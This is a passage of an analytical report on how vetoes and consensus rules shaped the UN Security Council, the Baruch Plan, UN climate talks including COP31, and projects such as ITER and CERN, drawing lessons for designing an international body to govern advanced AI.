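A sponsor who expects a veto may never ask for a vote. Diplomats call this the hidden veto, and counts of vetoes leave it out, so they understate how much the power blocks. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for invading Iraq, after France made clear that it would vote against it. The draft may have lacked the nine votes it needed anyway, so the threat of a veto may not have been what stopped it. The invasion began days later without the Council's approval.

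Sponsors may also weaken a draft and still have it vetoed. In spring 2026, with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped by war, Bahrain proposed a resolution to reopen the strait. An early version would have authorised force. The sponsors dropped that provision for fear of a veto, according to Interfax (2026), and France, Russia and China all objected to it. The remaining text mainly encouraged countries to coordinate defensive efforts. It still won only 11 votes, and Arab News' *Russia, China veto Security Council resolution on protecting Strait of Hormuz shipping* reported that Russia and China vetoed it. The lists record this as one veto, without showing that the sponsors had already removed most of the draft's substance.

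Permanent members can also block the Council's staff and committees. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that, more than eight months into the year, the Council's Iran sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work because members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees. In April, Russia and China had also rejected eight experts proposed for the panel, months before they vetoed the panel itself. An AI inspectorate that needed its members' consent to appoint inspectors could fail in the same way without a vote on any violation.

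The 2026 search for a new Secretary-General shows the hidden veto unusually clearly, because the Council holds secret straw polls in which the permanent members use coloured ballots. The Council devised these polls in the early 1980s, when vetoes had blocked both leading candidates. By early December it had held ten in the current search. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest with 11 votes of encouragement, more than the nine she needed, but two permanent members opposed her, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Their opposition does not count as a veto in the record, because the Council had not formally voted on any candidate.

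Veto counts can also overstate the veto's effect. A government sometimes tables a draft it knows will fail in order to embarrass whoever vetoes it, and Russia's ambassador accused the Americans of choosing confrontation in this way over the Iran panel. Newspapers also overcount vetoes. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* describes a Russian draft that won only four votes in March 2026. By the usual counting rule, set out in the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015), a permanent member's "no" is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, so the American vote was not a veto. Nobody has a good measure of the hidden veto, because that would require counting the resolutions governments would have proposed in a Council without vetoes.

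### The plan to put atomic energy under one world authority

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of atomic energy. The plan is the closest precedent for global control of advanced AI, and people often blame the veto for its failure.

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. In March a group advising the American government, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. They therefore wanted an international authority to own uranium mines, refineries and reactors that produced dangerous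 material, and to license safer work to national bodies. If these plants were spread among many countries, a government that seized the ones on its soil would give everyone else a clear warning and perhaps a year to respond. The report proposed no punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to present the American position, kept most of this and added enforcement. He told the commission on 14 June that violators should face swift and certain punishment and that no permanent member should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would keep its atomic monopoly until a system of control was working, then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge.

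Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and governments would punish violations under their own laws. International control could follow. Gromyko refused any change to the veto. But by the end of 1946 Soviet diplomats accepted that the veto should not interfere with inspectors' daily work, and in 1947 they offered periodic international inspection of declared plants. They never accepted foreign ownership or gave up the veto on punishment.

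At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union did not veto the plan, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until 22 June 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the commission's third report, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

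Baruch's demand gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to refuse, since the Charter they had signed a year earlier guaranteed the veto. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the March report, thought the demand added little, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. Dropping the demand might have kept the talks going longer.

The evidence that mistrust would have defeated the plan anyway is stronger. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up days before the commission voted. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. In August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to a body in which it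 expected to be outvoted, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check that others weren't building them. Removing the veto from either plan would not have settled who had to go first.

No voting rule inside the authority could have made the Soviet Union join. The ten governments that voted for the plan could have set up an authority among themselves, but it would have had no control over Soviet uranium. A world AI body that tried to bind the United States or China would face a similar problem. If the leading country keeps its best systems until everyone else has accepted inspection, the others will suspect that it means to keep them for good. If it gives them up first, it has to trust inspectors who have not yet started work.

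The comparison is limited because in 1946 one government had the weapon and owned the plants that made it, while companies build today's leading AI systems in more than one country. Governments also knew what a working bomb could do, but they have no comparable shared understanding of superintelligence, which could make them slower to give anything up.

### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that outvoting a great power doesn't stop it, and may drive it out of the only body where its rivals can still talk to it. Their best example is the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In some disputes the League did not count the votes of the parties, which is close to what Baruch wanted for violators. In February 1933, after Japan seized Manchuria, the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan opposed. Japan left the League and kept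 Manchuria. Germany left the same year and Italy four years later. No permanent member has left the UN, although other things, including fear of nuclear war, have also kept them talking.

The veto also prevents the Council from going to war against one of its own permanent members. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council to protest the exclusion of Communist China, so it could not veto the resolutions that called for military help to South Korea. By the end of that year, troops under UN command were fighting the Chinese army. Someone who fears war over AI more than slow decisions might accept a lot of deadlock to avoid a similar conflict.

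But the veto does little to protect countries without one. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. Four years later, American and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war that the Council has been unable to end. If a world body governing AI had the same rule, the United States and China could block decisions hostile to them, while other countries would be exposed to whatever those two built.

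### What passes, and what happens after a veto

The Council can act fast when no permanent member feels threatened. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it unanimously ordered every state to cut off terrorists' money. In April 2004, seven months after President Bush asked for such a resolution, it passed Resolution 1540, which required all states to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution bound every UN member at once, whereas a treaty would have bound only the countries that ratified it. Resolution 1540 is a reasonable model for rules against criminals who build or steal dangerous AI, but a much worse one for limits on the leading developers, because it required the great powers to restrain people whom none of them wanted armed. Its enforcement is also weak, since its committee reads countries'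 reports but has no power to inspect the countries.

When a veto blocks action, the General Assembly can take the matter up. Its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 lets it meet at a day's notice and recommend measures, including force. The Council's decision to call such a meeting is procedural, so nobody can veto it. The results have depended on who was willing to apply pressure. In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the fighting over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union vetoed one on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly took up both crises. It sent the first UN peacekeeping force to Egypt, and Britain and France withdrew within weeks, mainly because the United States refused to help Britain through a currency crisis. Nobody applied comparable pressure to the Soviet Union, and its army stayed in Hungary. In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the Assembly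 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not comply.

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes one such debate, where China defended its veto of the Iran panel. Governments have to explain themselves in public at these meetings, but the meetings can't overturn the veto, and the Assembly's president said they "cannot substitute" for action by the Council.

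The debates don't seem to deter vetoes either. In the 41 months after the Assembly adopted the procedure, permanent members blocked 17 proposals on the Library's list, compared with eight in the 41 months before. Wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, and there might have been more vetoes without the debates. But a government willing to vote alone against the fourteen other Council members can already tolerate a good deal of embarrassment.

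## What do thirty years of climate talks show?

At the UN climate talks, almost every government has something close to a veto, whereas only five have one on the Security Council. If universal vetoes cause deadlock and weak rules, the effect should be visible in these talks. They take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992. Its 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP, and decide by consensus.

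### The voting rule that nobody adopted

Governments never chose to run the climate talks by consensus. The Convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Rule 42 of the secretariat's routine draft would have had countries try for consensus and, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds vote.

*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, fought the last-resort vote. Lobbyists with links to fossil-fuel and car companies advised them and openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

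The oil exporters got unexpected help from the United States and France, which wanted consensus on financial decisions because the countries that receive climate money outnumber the countries that pay it. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains the two surviving versions of Rule 42. Alternative A allows a two-thirds vote on most things but has an optional exception that keeps consensus for money. Alternative B requires consensus on most things but allows a two-thirds vote on money. Alternative A would have protected donors but let oil exporters be outvoted, and Alternative B would have done the reverse. The Berlin conference applied the draft rules without Rule 42, and every COP since has done the same.

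The climate talks run on consensus because the founders left the voting rule to a later meeting, where every member had a veto over it. Wide membership isn't the reason, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has about as many members and, like most other environmental treaties, allows a vote as a last resort. The founders did write one voting rule into the Convention itself, a three-quarters majority for amendments, and it still stands. Anyone designing a world body for AI should probably settle its voting rules in the founding treaty, before there are decisions for members to block.

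### How many objections does it take?

The Convention doesn't define consensus. In practice the person chairing the meeting decides which objections to hear, and the chairs have not been consistent.

At Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders that included the American president and the Chinese premier negotiated the Copenhagen Accord. Six countries opposed it in the closing session, and the conference didn't adopt it. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to the Cancún Agreements, which contained much of the same deal. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican minister chairing the talks, overruled Bolivia, declaring that "consensus does not mean unanimity". The Copenhagen deadlock therefore delayed those parts of the deal by about a year. In Doha in 2012, the chair ignored Russia's request to speak and declared an extension of the Kyoto Protocol adopted. In Paris in 2015, the chair likewise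 ignored Nicaragua's request and declared the Paris Agreement adopted.

Other objectors got their way. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States stopped a COP from welcoming a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. In 2021 China, India and South Africa got a call for the "phaseout" of coal softened to "phase down" at the last minute. Chairs seem to overrule countries the deal can do without, which is close to Underdal's point that only pivotal parties have a real veto. But the six objectors at Copenhagen blocked a deal although none was a great power, and Russia has been overruled although it is one of the world's largest emitters.

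Overruling Russia also delayed later talks. Six months after Doha, Russia demanded a full review of how the talks make decisions, and the argument over whether to put it on the agenda took up an entire session of one of the Convention's two permanent negotiating bodies.

The prospect of a vote has sometimes helped to break a deadlock. In 2012 countries could not agree on who should chair the group that would negotiate what became the Paris Agreement. A South African ambassador threatened to call a vote, which the rules allow for electing officers, and the countries agreed on co-chairs without voting. The episode fits Buchanan and Tullock's account of holdouts.

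This vagueness has probably saved several agreements. It would be harder to accept in a body that controlled advanced AI, because a government would want to know whether its objection would count before it gave up control of its most powerful systems.

### COP31 in Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026 and was due to close on the 20th. Turkey presided and Australia led the negotiations. They wanted governments to adopt an overall political statement, or cover decision, called the Antalya Pact.

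Most of the fight was about the phrase "transition away from fossil fuels", which governments had agreed to at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. That was the first time a cover decision had mentioned such a transition, 31 years after they signed the Convention. The first Antalya draft, on 16 November, contained options that would have repeated or strengthened the promise. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reported that these options were gone from the 19 November draft and still missing from the last one, dated 2 a.m. on the 22nd. The last draft kept an aim to expand carbon capture to about a billion tonnes by 2035, and referred to the Dubai decision without naming coal, oil or gas.

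The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the omission to Russia and a Saudi-led group of OPEC members, who blocked any wording on fossil fuels. These countries had interests at stake, but they also gave reasons. Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit* reports that Saudi Arabia wanted countries to choose among climate solutions according to their circumstances, and that Russia's delegate warned that cutting fuel supply faster than demand could cause shortages and price shocks.

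Late on Saturday night Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister presiding over COP31, told delegates he believed all the parties could agree on the new text. But on Sunday, 44 hours after the scheduled close, the European Union rejected it, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reported. Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands objected too. China's delegate still had concerns but was open to supporting the text as a signal of unity, according to ABC Color's *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31* (2026). The conference ended after almost 50 hours of overtime. It was the longest COP ever and the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement.

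Although COP31 ended without a final pact, countries agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included rules for a two-year programme of talks on climate finance, guidance on carbon markets and a three-year extension of work on helping workers and communities through the energy transition. Many of the 36 were procedural. Countries didn't agree to extend their programme of work on cutting emissions, and Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that the previous COP's promise to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035 still has no baseline to measure it against.

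The Antalya talks ended in deadlock because states that wanted stronger action used the same blocking power as Saudi Arabia. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would have predicted a weak pact instead.

The default outcome helps explain this. In the earlier example of ten states voting on a safety rule, failure left them with no rule, so even the strictest state would accept a very weak one. But suppose an earlier meeting had set the strictness at 30. A state that wanted 100 would then refuse a new rule of 20. For the EU, the Dubai promise was like that earlier rule. It would survive if the Antalya talks failed, whereas a new text without it might suggest that governments had gone back on it. OPEC's secretary general disputed this, arguing that the pact recalled the Dubai decision in full. Refusing a weak text may also get a better offer next time, but it's too early to tell.

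In a world AI body with vetoes, the members who care most about safety may therefore sometimes stop it from acting.

### Who was to blame?

Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, who spoke for the EU, said oil states had hijacked the summit. By his account, more than 130 parties refused a decision that left out fossil fuels, and a small minority blocked the one they wanted.

In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for the Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation that champions developing countries' interests. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weakness on finance. They add that the claim of 130 supporters "fell flat" because more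 than 100 developing countries, in the African Group, the Arab Group and several other blocs, did not support the EU's demand for a roadmap away from fossil fuels.

The two counts can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because 130 and 100 add up to more than the 198 parties. But they may not, since a country could oppose the roadmap and still dislike a pact that never mentioned fossil fuels. Blocs also divide, and Chatterjee and Kung themselves report that some small island states and some of the poorest countries joined the EU in pressing the presidency, while others from the same blocs opposed it. Neither account comes from a neutral party, and much of the Third World Network's account relies on unnamed sources.

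The hosts disagreed as well. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected over trade. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, remembered Saudi Arabia saying "these words must be out". The two accounts could describe different moments in a long night, but the presidency also had reason to blame someone else for its failure.

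Still, the accounts agree that the Saudi-led group could keep wording out, the EU could block any text that lacked it, and nobody had a way to settle the dispute.

### Would voting have helped?

In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed a way around Rule 42. They wanted to amend the Convention, which takes three-quarters of the votes, instead of adopting the rules of procedure, which takes consensus. Under UNFCCC's *Revised proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico* (2011), countries would still try for consensus first and, if that failed, decide by a three-quarters vote. Decisions about funding would still require consensus, presumably to reassure donors. Chile, Colombia, Panama and Indonesia backed the idea.

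The proposed amendment to allow voting never won enough support. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so some parties might have accepted voting while others didn't. Delegates stopped discussing the proposal in 2018 and put it aside again on the first day in Antalya. Bowen's complaint that "you also need consensus to change consensus" overstated the legal obstacle but was about right politically.

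Before COP31 ended, Panama went further and called in an open letter for a path to simple majority voting, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. Whether any of these rules would have saved the fossil-fuel wording depends on whose numbers were right. The EU would cast one vote for each of its members, so there would be at most 197 votes.

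| Voting rule | Votes needed if all 197 states vote yes or no | Would 130 votes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as Panama wants | 99 | Yes |
| Two-thirds, as in draft Rule 42 | 132 | Just short |
| Three-quarters, as Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed | 148 | No |

Abstentions don't count under the last two rules, so 130 might be enough for two-thirds if some countries abstained. But if more than 100 countries opposed the wording, as Chatterjee and Kung suggest, it would have failed under every rule in the table. A simple majority might even have passed the pact that the EU rejected. Voting would make deadlock less likely, but it would not necessarily produce stronger rules. A world AI body could also vote for weak rules if most governments cared more about getting access to advanced AI than about limiting it.

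Chatterjee and Kung report that during the bargaining, Arab Group negotiators, along with others from developing countries, told the Australians to leave anything that lacked consensus out of the cover decision. One developing country's negotiator suggested that the presidency could put the rest in its own declaration. An oil exporter has an obvious reason to want the protection of consensus, since a majority that relies mostly on imported fuel would bear little of the cost of ending oil sales.

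Indu Murthy, a researcher at an Indian policy institute, told National Herald that a majority can pass decisions but can't compel countries to cut emissions, and that countries that keep losing votes may walk away. This is a serious objection to majority voting in climate policy, because governments must carry out the cuts at home.

The reforms so far don't change the voting rule. On 3 December 2026 Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, announced that his secretariat would take a stronger role in advising each year's presidency, conduct diplomacy all year to find obstacles earlier, and focus more on carrying out existing promises. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reported that he would support requests for further changes. With better preparation, the hosts might not have been surprised in Antalya, but it wouldn't have changed what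 Saudi Arabia or the EU was willing to sign. Some states that want to move faster have begun to work together outside the talks, in a group named after a meeting in Santa Marta, Colombia.

### What consensus produced

Depledge points out that the lack of a voting rule didn't prevent the two main agreements under the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. She also says a few objections have led governments to abandon, dilute or postpone countless decisions.

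The Paris Agreement succeeded partly by reducing what governments had to agree on. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding emission limits for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under Paris, every country submits its own climate plan every five years, and each plan is expected to be more ambitious than the last. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and a joint review every five years compares progress with that goal. Countries are legally required to submit plans and report on them, but not to meet their targets.

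Letting each country set its own target is a clever way to cope with vetoes, because the least willing country can choose a low target without holding down anyone else's. But nothing forces the targets to add up to the shared goal, and a government that changes its mind can leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice.

Stiell defends consensus by pointing to its results. He says the Paris Agreement helped lower projected warming by the end of the century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Even if both figures are right, it is hard to credit the talks with the whole difference, for three reasons.

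The starting figure of about 5°C is high. Several estimates of the warming expected under 2015 policies were closer to 3.5°C. The fall from 3.5°C would be 0.9 degrees instead of about 2.4, so more than half of the claimed improvement may come from the choice of starting point.

Other causes also contributed. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper, largely because of German subsidies, Chinese factories and other national policies, some of which began well before the Paris Agreement. The talks may have encouraged those policies, and many governments adopted net-zero targets after signing the agreement. But nearly every country joined, so there is no good comparison group to show what governments would have done without it.

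Finally, the better outlook is only a projection. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still higher than in 2015, and the UN's environment agency now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. The talks probably deserve some credit for the better outlook, but it is hard to say how much.

Something like the Paris design could work for parts of AI governance where each country's effort is useful whatever the others do, such as publishing safety plans or reporting large training runs. Cutting emissions works this way, since every tonne of carbon that a country doesn't emit helps a little. Superintelligence may not, because if a single developer lost control of one, everyone else's precautions might make little difference. The Paris Agreement also came 23 years after the Convention, and some people expect superintelligence within a decade.

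## What do large international science projects show?

Large science projects are closer than climate treaties to the joint AGI project that MacAskill describes, because governments build something together that none wants to pay for alone, rather than agreeing to hold back. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is the usual cautionary example. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, so it includes most of the powers that would have to agree on advanced AI. It is very late and far over budget. The reasons are hard to separate, because ITER is run by an awkward committee and is also one of the most difficult machines anyone has tried to build. It has to hold a gas at 150 million degrees inside magnetic fields and produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating puts in.

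### The suppliers sit on the board

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) puts a council of the seven members in charge. The council must agree unanimously on the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of director-general, the main management structure, new members and amendments. On most other matters, members seek consensus first and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted by contribution. Europe pays 45.46 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members pay 9.09 per cent each, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a review by the US Government Accountability Office.

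ITER's members contribute mostly parts rather than money. They all want experience in what could become a lucrative industry, so the treaty divides the reactor among them, and each member has a "domestic agency" that hires its own companies to make its share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), Congress had already required in 2005 that the American share of the high-technology components be at least proportionate to the country's payments, and that the country not pay for cost overruns on other members' components.

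Each government's demand was reasonable, but together they split the work of building ITER in a strange way. Science (2014) reported that factories in six nations made the superconducting cable for the magnets. Europe and South Korea split the steel vessel that surrounds the hot gas. According to *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, the two used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and each had to build its own mock-ups and prove its own methods, although the central ITER Organization had to fit all the pieces together. Any change to one part affected others, which led to constant exchanges between the organisation, the member countries and their suppliers. With one central organisation and seven agencies, up to 28 pairs of bodies might have to agree on how their work fits together (8 × 7 ÷ 2), though the real number is lower because many parts never touch. A single buyer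 with seven contractors has only seven relationships to manage.

A bigger problem may be that ITER's managers cannot fire a late supplier. The supplier's government sits on the council that appoints the managers. Science reported that when conflicts arose, domestic agencies sometimes went behind the managers' backs to their council delegates, who put pressure on the managers.

### How late and how expensive?

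| Plan | First experiments | Start of fusion with deuterium and tritium, the full-power fuel |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty was signed, 2006 | 2016 | |
| Schedule in force in 2014 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 revision | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 revision | 2034 | 2039 |

*35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, from the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts ITER's total delay at about 18 years. That count compares different kinds of first experiment. Under the 2016 plan, the machine would have started with a brief, low-energy test in hydrogen, because key parts would not have been ready, followed by four more stages of assembly and operation. ITER (2024) explained at a press conference that the new plan drops this test and begins with a more complete machine. The start of experiments therefore slipped nine years, but full magnetic energy slipped only three, from 2033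 to 2036, and deuterium–tritium fusion slipped four.

ITER's cost is harder to establish, and nobody can give a firm total, because members contribute parts and each values its share in its own currency. GAO gives an original estimate of about $5 billion in 2002 dollars, which officials prepared to divide costs among the members. By 2010 the estimate had reached about €15 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the cost rose from $10 billion to a little over $20 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported American estimates of $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion for a 9.1 per cent share. If every member's costs ran at that rate, the reactor would cost between $43 billion and $71 billion. American parts may be unusually expensive,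 so these figures only illustrate how uncertain the total is.

### The 2013 assessment

The treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third one in 2013. The council was so worried about how outsiders would read the report that it shared it only with a few senior managers and council members. Somebody leaked the summary to the *New Yorker* anyway. It warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

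Madia's team found that political considerations often swayed council votes and that the council acted only when unanimous, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. Management was top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of the staff had to match the division of funding. The central organisation and the domestic agencies didn't work as one team. Madia's team recommended a new director-general, far fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule.

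The finding about unanimity is the best evidence from ITER against vetoes, but the treaty didn't require unanimity for routine decisions. ITER's members could have voted and chose not to, as WTO members have, so a better voting rule would have done little good unless members were willing to use it.

The deal that ended an earlier deadlock had also affected who ran the project. From December 2003 to June 2005, according to the European Commission, the members were split between a French site and a Japanese one. Japan gave way in return for European support for a Japanese director-general, contracts worth about a tenth of the construction cost and extra staff posts, according to EU Monitor. After the first Japanese director-general, the partners let Japan fill the post again with Osamu Motojima, whom Madia's team wanted to replace. Motojima complained that he could not always appoint the best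 people regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the council, replied that Motojima could have done so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. This kind of side payment gets a reluctant state to agree, but in this case it harmed the project for years.

National bias probably doesn't explain the findings. All three assessors were American, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), and a leading American senator was then threatening to cut off ITER's money, but an Indian team had raised many of the same issues in 2011. The council accepted all the recommendations, and in March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot as its new director-general and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

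### How much of the delay is politics?

Nobody has published a reliable split between delay caused by governance and delay caused by new engineering. GAO comes closest, for the American share alone. That estimate rose from at most $2.2 billion in 2008 to $3.915 billion in 2013, and the auditors listed the additions:

| Reason for the increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Better understanding of what the American parts would cost | 770 |
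| Larger reserves for risk | 681 |
| Delays, both in the international schedule and from limits on American funding | 544 |
| Higher cash payments to the ITER Organization | 348 |
| Extra parts the United States agreed to supply | 39 |

These increases total $2,382 million, but the net rise is $1,715 million because the 2008 figure already included $667 million for unknown risks. The largest increase came from engineers learning what the parts would cost. Delay itself accounts for less than a quarter, and some of it came from the US government, which raised costs by spreading its payments over more years. But reserves for risk and higher cash payments also grow when a project runs late, so delay's full share is probably more than a quarter.

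The two causes also make each other worse. American officials believed that ITER's design was 80 to 90 per cent complete when they signed in 2006. It was actually about 40 per cent complete, and a review in 2007 called for extensive changes. Any owner would have had to redesign the machine, but seven governments had already divided up the work of building it, so a design change could mean renegotiating who did what.

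ITER blamed its 2024 revision on the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, quality problems and over-optimistic planning. In slides, Becoulet, a physicist at ITER, also listed late deliveries and trouble with the regulator. Neither list mentions the council, though a director-general who works for seven governments has good reason not to blame them. Some of the faults look purely technical. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the vessel's thermal shield. Stress from bending and welding, together with chlorine left over from silver plating, had cracked the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted a module weighing over a thousand tonnes back out of the reactor pit. Changing the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten cost about another $1 billion.

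National projects in similar fields have gone badly too. The National Ignition Facility, the American government's laser fusion laboratory in California, opened in 2009, about seven years late and at roughly three times the original price. In 2022, a decade after its target date, it first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered. The United States also began building a particle accelerator in Texas that would have been larger than any at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent. These are well-known failures and a poor sample of national projects in general, but they make it hard to believe that a single owner would have finished ITER in 2016. ITER was going to be late anyway, and its politics probably added years to the delay.

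Recent progress also suggests that competent management can work even under a council that demands unanimity, since the members and the treaty are the same as in 2013. ITER (2025) reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. By October 2026 the last section of the vessel had arrived and six of the nine modules were in place, nearly half a year early, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. South Korea made four of the sections instead of the two first planned. However, this schedule was easier to beat because the council had just relaxed it. The reforms of 2015 also didn't prevent ITER from missing its next deadline. In 2016 the council called its December 2025 date "challenging but technically achievable", according to Nuclear Engineering International. ITER had admitted by October 2020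 that it would miss the date, yet a replacement plan didn't reach the council until June 2024.

### Why CERN did better

CERN is the example supporters of international projects prefer. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Each member has one vote on the council, whatever it pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority, although members try to reach near-unanimity. Contributions are roughly proportional to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget.

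The more important difference from ITER may be that CERN's members pay cash into a central laboratory, which employs its own engineers, designs its own machines and chooses its suppliers. CERN's staff can change a magnet without the approval of a foreign agency that is also one of their employers.

Each CERN member state has one vote, but the largest funders still had something close to a veto over the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that smashes protons together, because the project would have been in trouble without their money. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states backed it. Germany and Britain held out until the two hosts, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay more, and the council approved the collider that December. But the dispute took six months, while ITER's members argued over a site for eighteen.

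CERN's Large Hadron Collider was meant to start in 2005. It started in September 2008, after costs had risen by hundreds of millions of Swiss francs, and an electrical fault then shut it down almost immediately for more than a year. It still began regular physics in 2010, and in 2012 it found the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had been looking for since the 1960s. Congress had cancelled the rival American collider in Texas after part of its tunnel was dug. Congress could do that with one vote, but a government that wants to end a CERN project has to persuade many others or break its commitments, which makes funding steadier.

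This comparison overstates how much CERN's voting rules helped. CERN built its collider in an existing tunnel with a team that had already built several accelerators, whereas the ITER Organization had to create an institution and a machine at the same time. CERN's members are also mostly friendly European democracies. So CERN is good evidence that 20 countries can run a project well, but much weaker evidence that the United States and China could run one together.

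### One partner in charge

The American space agency, NASA, is the dominant partner in the International Space Station. It leads a partnership with Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Space Agency. The partners try to reach consensus, but the NASA chair can decide if they fail to agree in time. The United States also held most of the power at first in Intelsat, the satellite consortium that MacAskill takes as a model.

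American leadership helped the International Space Station when a partner fell behind. Russia ran short of money, and the module that would house the first crew arrived more than two years late. NASA had paid for another Russian-built module and started work on a backup for the late one, and astronauts moved in in November 2000. People have lived there since. But American leadership did not make the project quick. In 1984 President Reagan asked for a station within a decade. An attempt to cancel it failed in the House of Representatives by a single vote in 1993, and NASA finished the main assembly in 2011, after several redesigns and the loss of a space shuttle.

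A dominant partner can also keep others out. The International Space Station partners never admitted China, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with it without special permission. China completed its own station in 2022. Excluding China mostly led to duplicated work and lost science, but a similar exclusion from a superintelligence project would mean a second project racing the first.

### What another partner costs

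Economists who study joint weapons projects have a rule of thumb that total development cost grows with the square root of the number of partners, and development time with the cube root. If a project would cost one country C, n countries pay C × √n in total, or C ÷ √n each.

| Equal partners | Total cost compared with one country | Each partner's payment | Time compared with one country |
|---|---|---|---|
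| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.6 |
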